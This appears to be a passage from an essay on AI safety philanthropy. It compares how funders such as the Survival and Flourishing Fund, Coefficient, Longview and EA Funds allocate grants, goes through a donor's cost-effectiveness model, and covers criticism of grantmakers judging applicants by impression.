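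For 2025, the fund added a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's values. In the example, it would pay for the school. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the simulated recommender recommended $676,000 of the $919,000 that went to the research group FAR AI, while the six recommenders in the main track together recommended only $63,000. By contrast, 97% of MIRI's $1.6 million came from the three recommenders in a track about AI and freedom.

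If all the applicants in a round work on the same danger, p_B doesn't affect this process, because each recommender only ranks the applicants. The simulated recommender also gives everyone equal influence, so a pessimist counts as much as the others despite giving smaller numbers. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, at $2 million to $4 million each. It therefore set the amounts for those causes before any recommender compared them with AI safety.

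The values that recommenders enter are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell what the recommenders assumed about the chance of catastrophe or about Q. But the published results suggest that the funder's trust in particular people matters a lot. The fund expected the freedom track to give out $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but its three recommenders ended up with $14 million, about 41% of the total. Jaan Tallinn, who provided the money, probably placed a high value on deferring to them or increased their share in his final adjustments.

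Some of the 2025 money, including $1.4 million of MIRI's total, came as pledges to match outside donations. The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted such pledges and accounted for the outside money they would need to raise. The baseline therefore enters the calculation, because the funder pays nothing on a pledge that other donors never match.

### Newer funders

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in 2026, also uses the S-Process, but with a lighter application and plans for four rounds a year, according to Manifund.

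The OpenAI Foundation is potentially far larger, but Manifund counts two staff members there working on AI safety grants, compared with 70 at Coefficient. The foundation hasn't published an estimate of p_B or a price per basis point. Its AI resilience budget covers several dangers, each of which would need a separate p_B.

Longview Philanthropy sends reports on its private funds directly to donors, mainly people who give more than $100,000, rather than publishing them. It says this lets the funds support confidential, ambitious or riskier projects. That is a fair reason for keeping some grants private, but it also means outsiders can't check whether Longview's estimates are any good. Its public summaries describe what grantees do. For 2025, Longview reports work such as arranging discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control.

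EA Funds is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that will make small, early grants, typically below $150,000. It expects most of these grants to achieve little or nothing, and a few big successes to make up for the rest. Suppose it makes 100 grants of $50,000, and one of them grows into an organization that lowers existential risk by half a basis point. The cost is $10 million per basis point. If only one grant in 1,000 succeeds to that degree, the cost is $100 million per basis point. A funder is unlikely to learn which of these success rates is right, even by studying each applicant carefully.

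A funder can also learn from a small grant. *Our grantmaking process*, published by a fund that the Long-Term Future Fund's team runs, gives the example of Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety. The team funded them partly to find out whether communicating technical ideas to the public could work, at a time when other funders were skeptical. A calculation that counts only the videos' direct effect on risk would leave out the value of finding this out.

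### A donor who shows his numbers

Michael Dickens, whose model of spending rates appeared earlier, has published unusually detailed reasons for his own donations. In 2024, he decided to give to AI policy, especially advocacy for slowing AI down, and assigned probabilities to many steps in his reasoning. He was 65% confident that, at current funding levels, money for reducing existential risk does more good than money for animal-focused work on the long-term future, and 80% confident that policy was more promising than technical research.

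He also built a rough model to compare policy with research. In the model, a donation is like a vote, which matters only if the result would otherwise be a tie. His median guesses were that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend only $1 billion. Both guesses are very uncertain, so a donation to research can still matter because total spending might end up close to the amount needed.

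The effect of extra spending depends on how uncertain the donor is about how much the field spends and how much it needs. Suppose the donor's best guess is that the field spends a hundredth of what it needs, and that both amounts follow log-normal distributions, as in his spending model. If the standard deviation of each is a factor of ten, research has about an 8% chance of succeeding, and doubling the spending raises it to 11%. If the standard deviation is only a factor of two, the chance starts at about one in a million and doubling the spending barely helps. The donor may therefore still have good reason to fund the field, but only if they are very unsure of their estimate.

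With Dickens's own inputs, policy came out about three times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000. Research was more cost-effective if the inputs gave alignment close to an even chance of being solved without government help.

Dickens admits he made the decision before he built the model. If the model's result had conflicted with his decision, he would have changed the model, and he would have changed his mind only if he couldn't find reasonable inputs that supported his choice. The factor of three is therefore weak evidence for policy. The model is more useful for showing which belief matters most, namely how likely research is to succeed without regulation. Readers who disagree with him about that likelihood can see why their donations should differ from his.

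### Judging people

Critics complain that AI safety grants depend on superficial impressions. In an online discussion of public funding, one participant argued that private funders at least understand the problem well enough to favor useful work, whereas politicians would give out money for political reasons or rely on the most prominent experts. Another replied, based on personal observation and conversations with funders, that grantmakers mostly don't look deeply into technical details and that spreading money more evenly probably wouldn't do much worse.

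A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, said the fund hires people for a month or two to allocate millions of dollars using common-sense ideas, such as that an organization seems good and needs money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do it too and shouldn't be short of grantmakers, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and should stop.

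A Coefficient grantmaker answered that a good organization can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from other sources, or it may be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's bar. Its needs may have grown since the last grant, or Coefficient may not have read its application yet. The grantmaker also knew of private information that counted against some of the other fund's choices.

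The reason for the gap matters to an outside donor. If the application is waiting in a queue, a gift mostly gets the money there sooner. If the organization falls below Coefficient's bar, the gift pays for work that wouldn't otherwise happen but that Coefficient considers worse than its alternatives. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which explanation applied to each applicant.

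The best practical argument for quick judgments is that grantmakers have little time. A new grantmaker who moves $30 million a year handles about $120,000 per working day, so spending five days modeling a $1 million grant would delay $600,000 of other grants. That can be worthwhile if the model might reverse the decision, but not if it only adds a doubtful number to a proposal that already looks excellent. A month of extra analysis is easier to justify for a $160 million grant because much more money is at stake.

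Judging people is also reasonable when a project is new, because the founders may change the plan but will probably still be running it. However, it favors applicants whom funders already know. One person discussing Coefficient's hiring noted that the recent graduates Coefficient cited as successful grantmakers had all attended Harvard or Oxford. Campos and Schiff describe close ties between the field's donors and its intellectual community, a community other scholars have criticized as nearly a monoculture. People with similar training may trust one another's judgment and miss the same problems.

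Judgment can also fail badly. A commenter cited Coefficient's old grant to OpenAI as one that looks terrible in hindsight, and wanted the foundation to explain publicly what went wrong. If that grant helped start a dangerous race, it belongs in World D. A model that allowed only for success or no effect would have left out that danger too.

If funders published their reasons, outsiders could at least learn from such cases. EA Funds promises to assess impact and explain selected grants in quarterly reports on its new fund, and expects to publish the first before the end of 2026.
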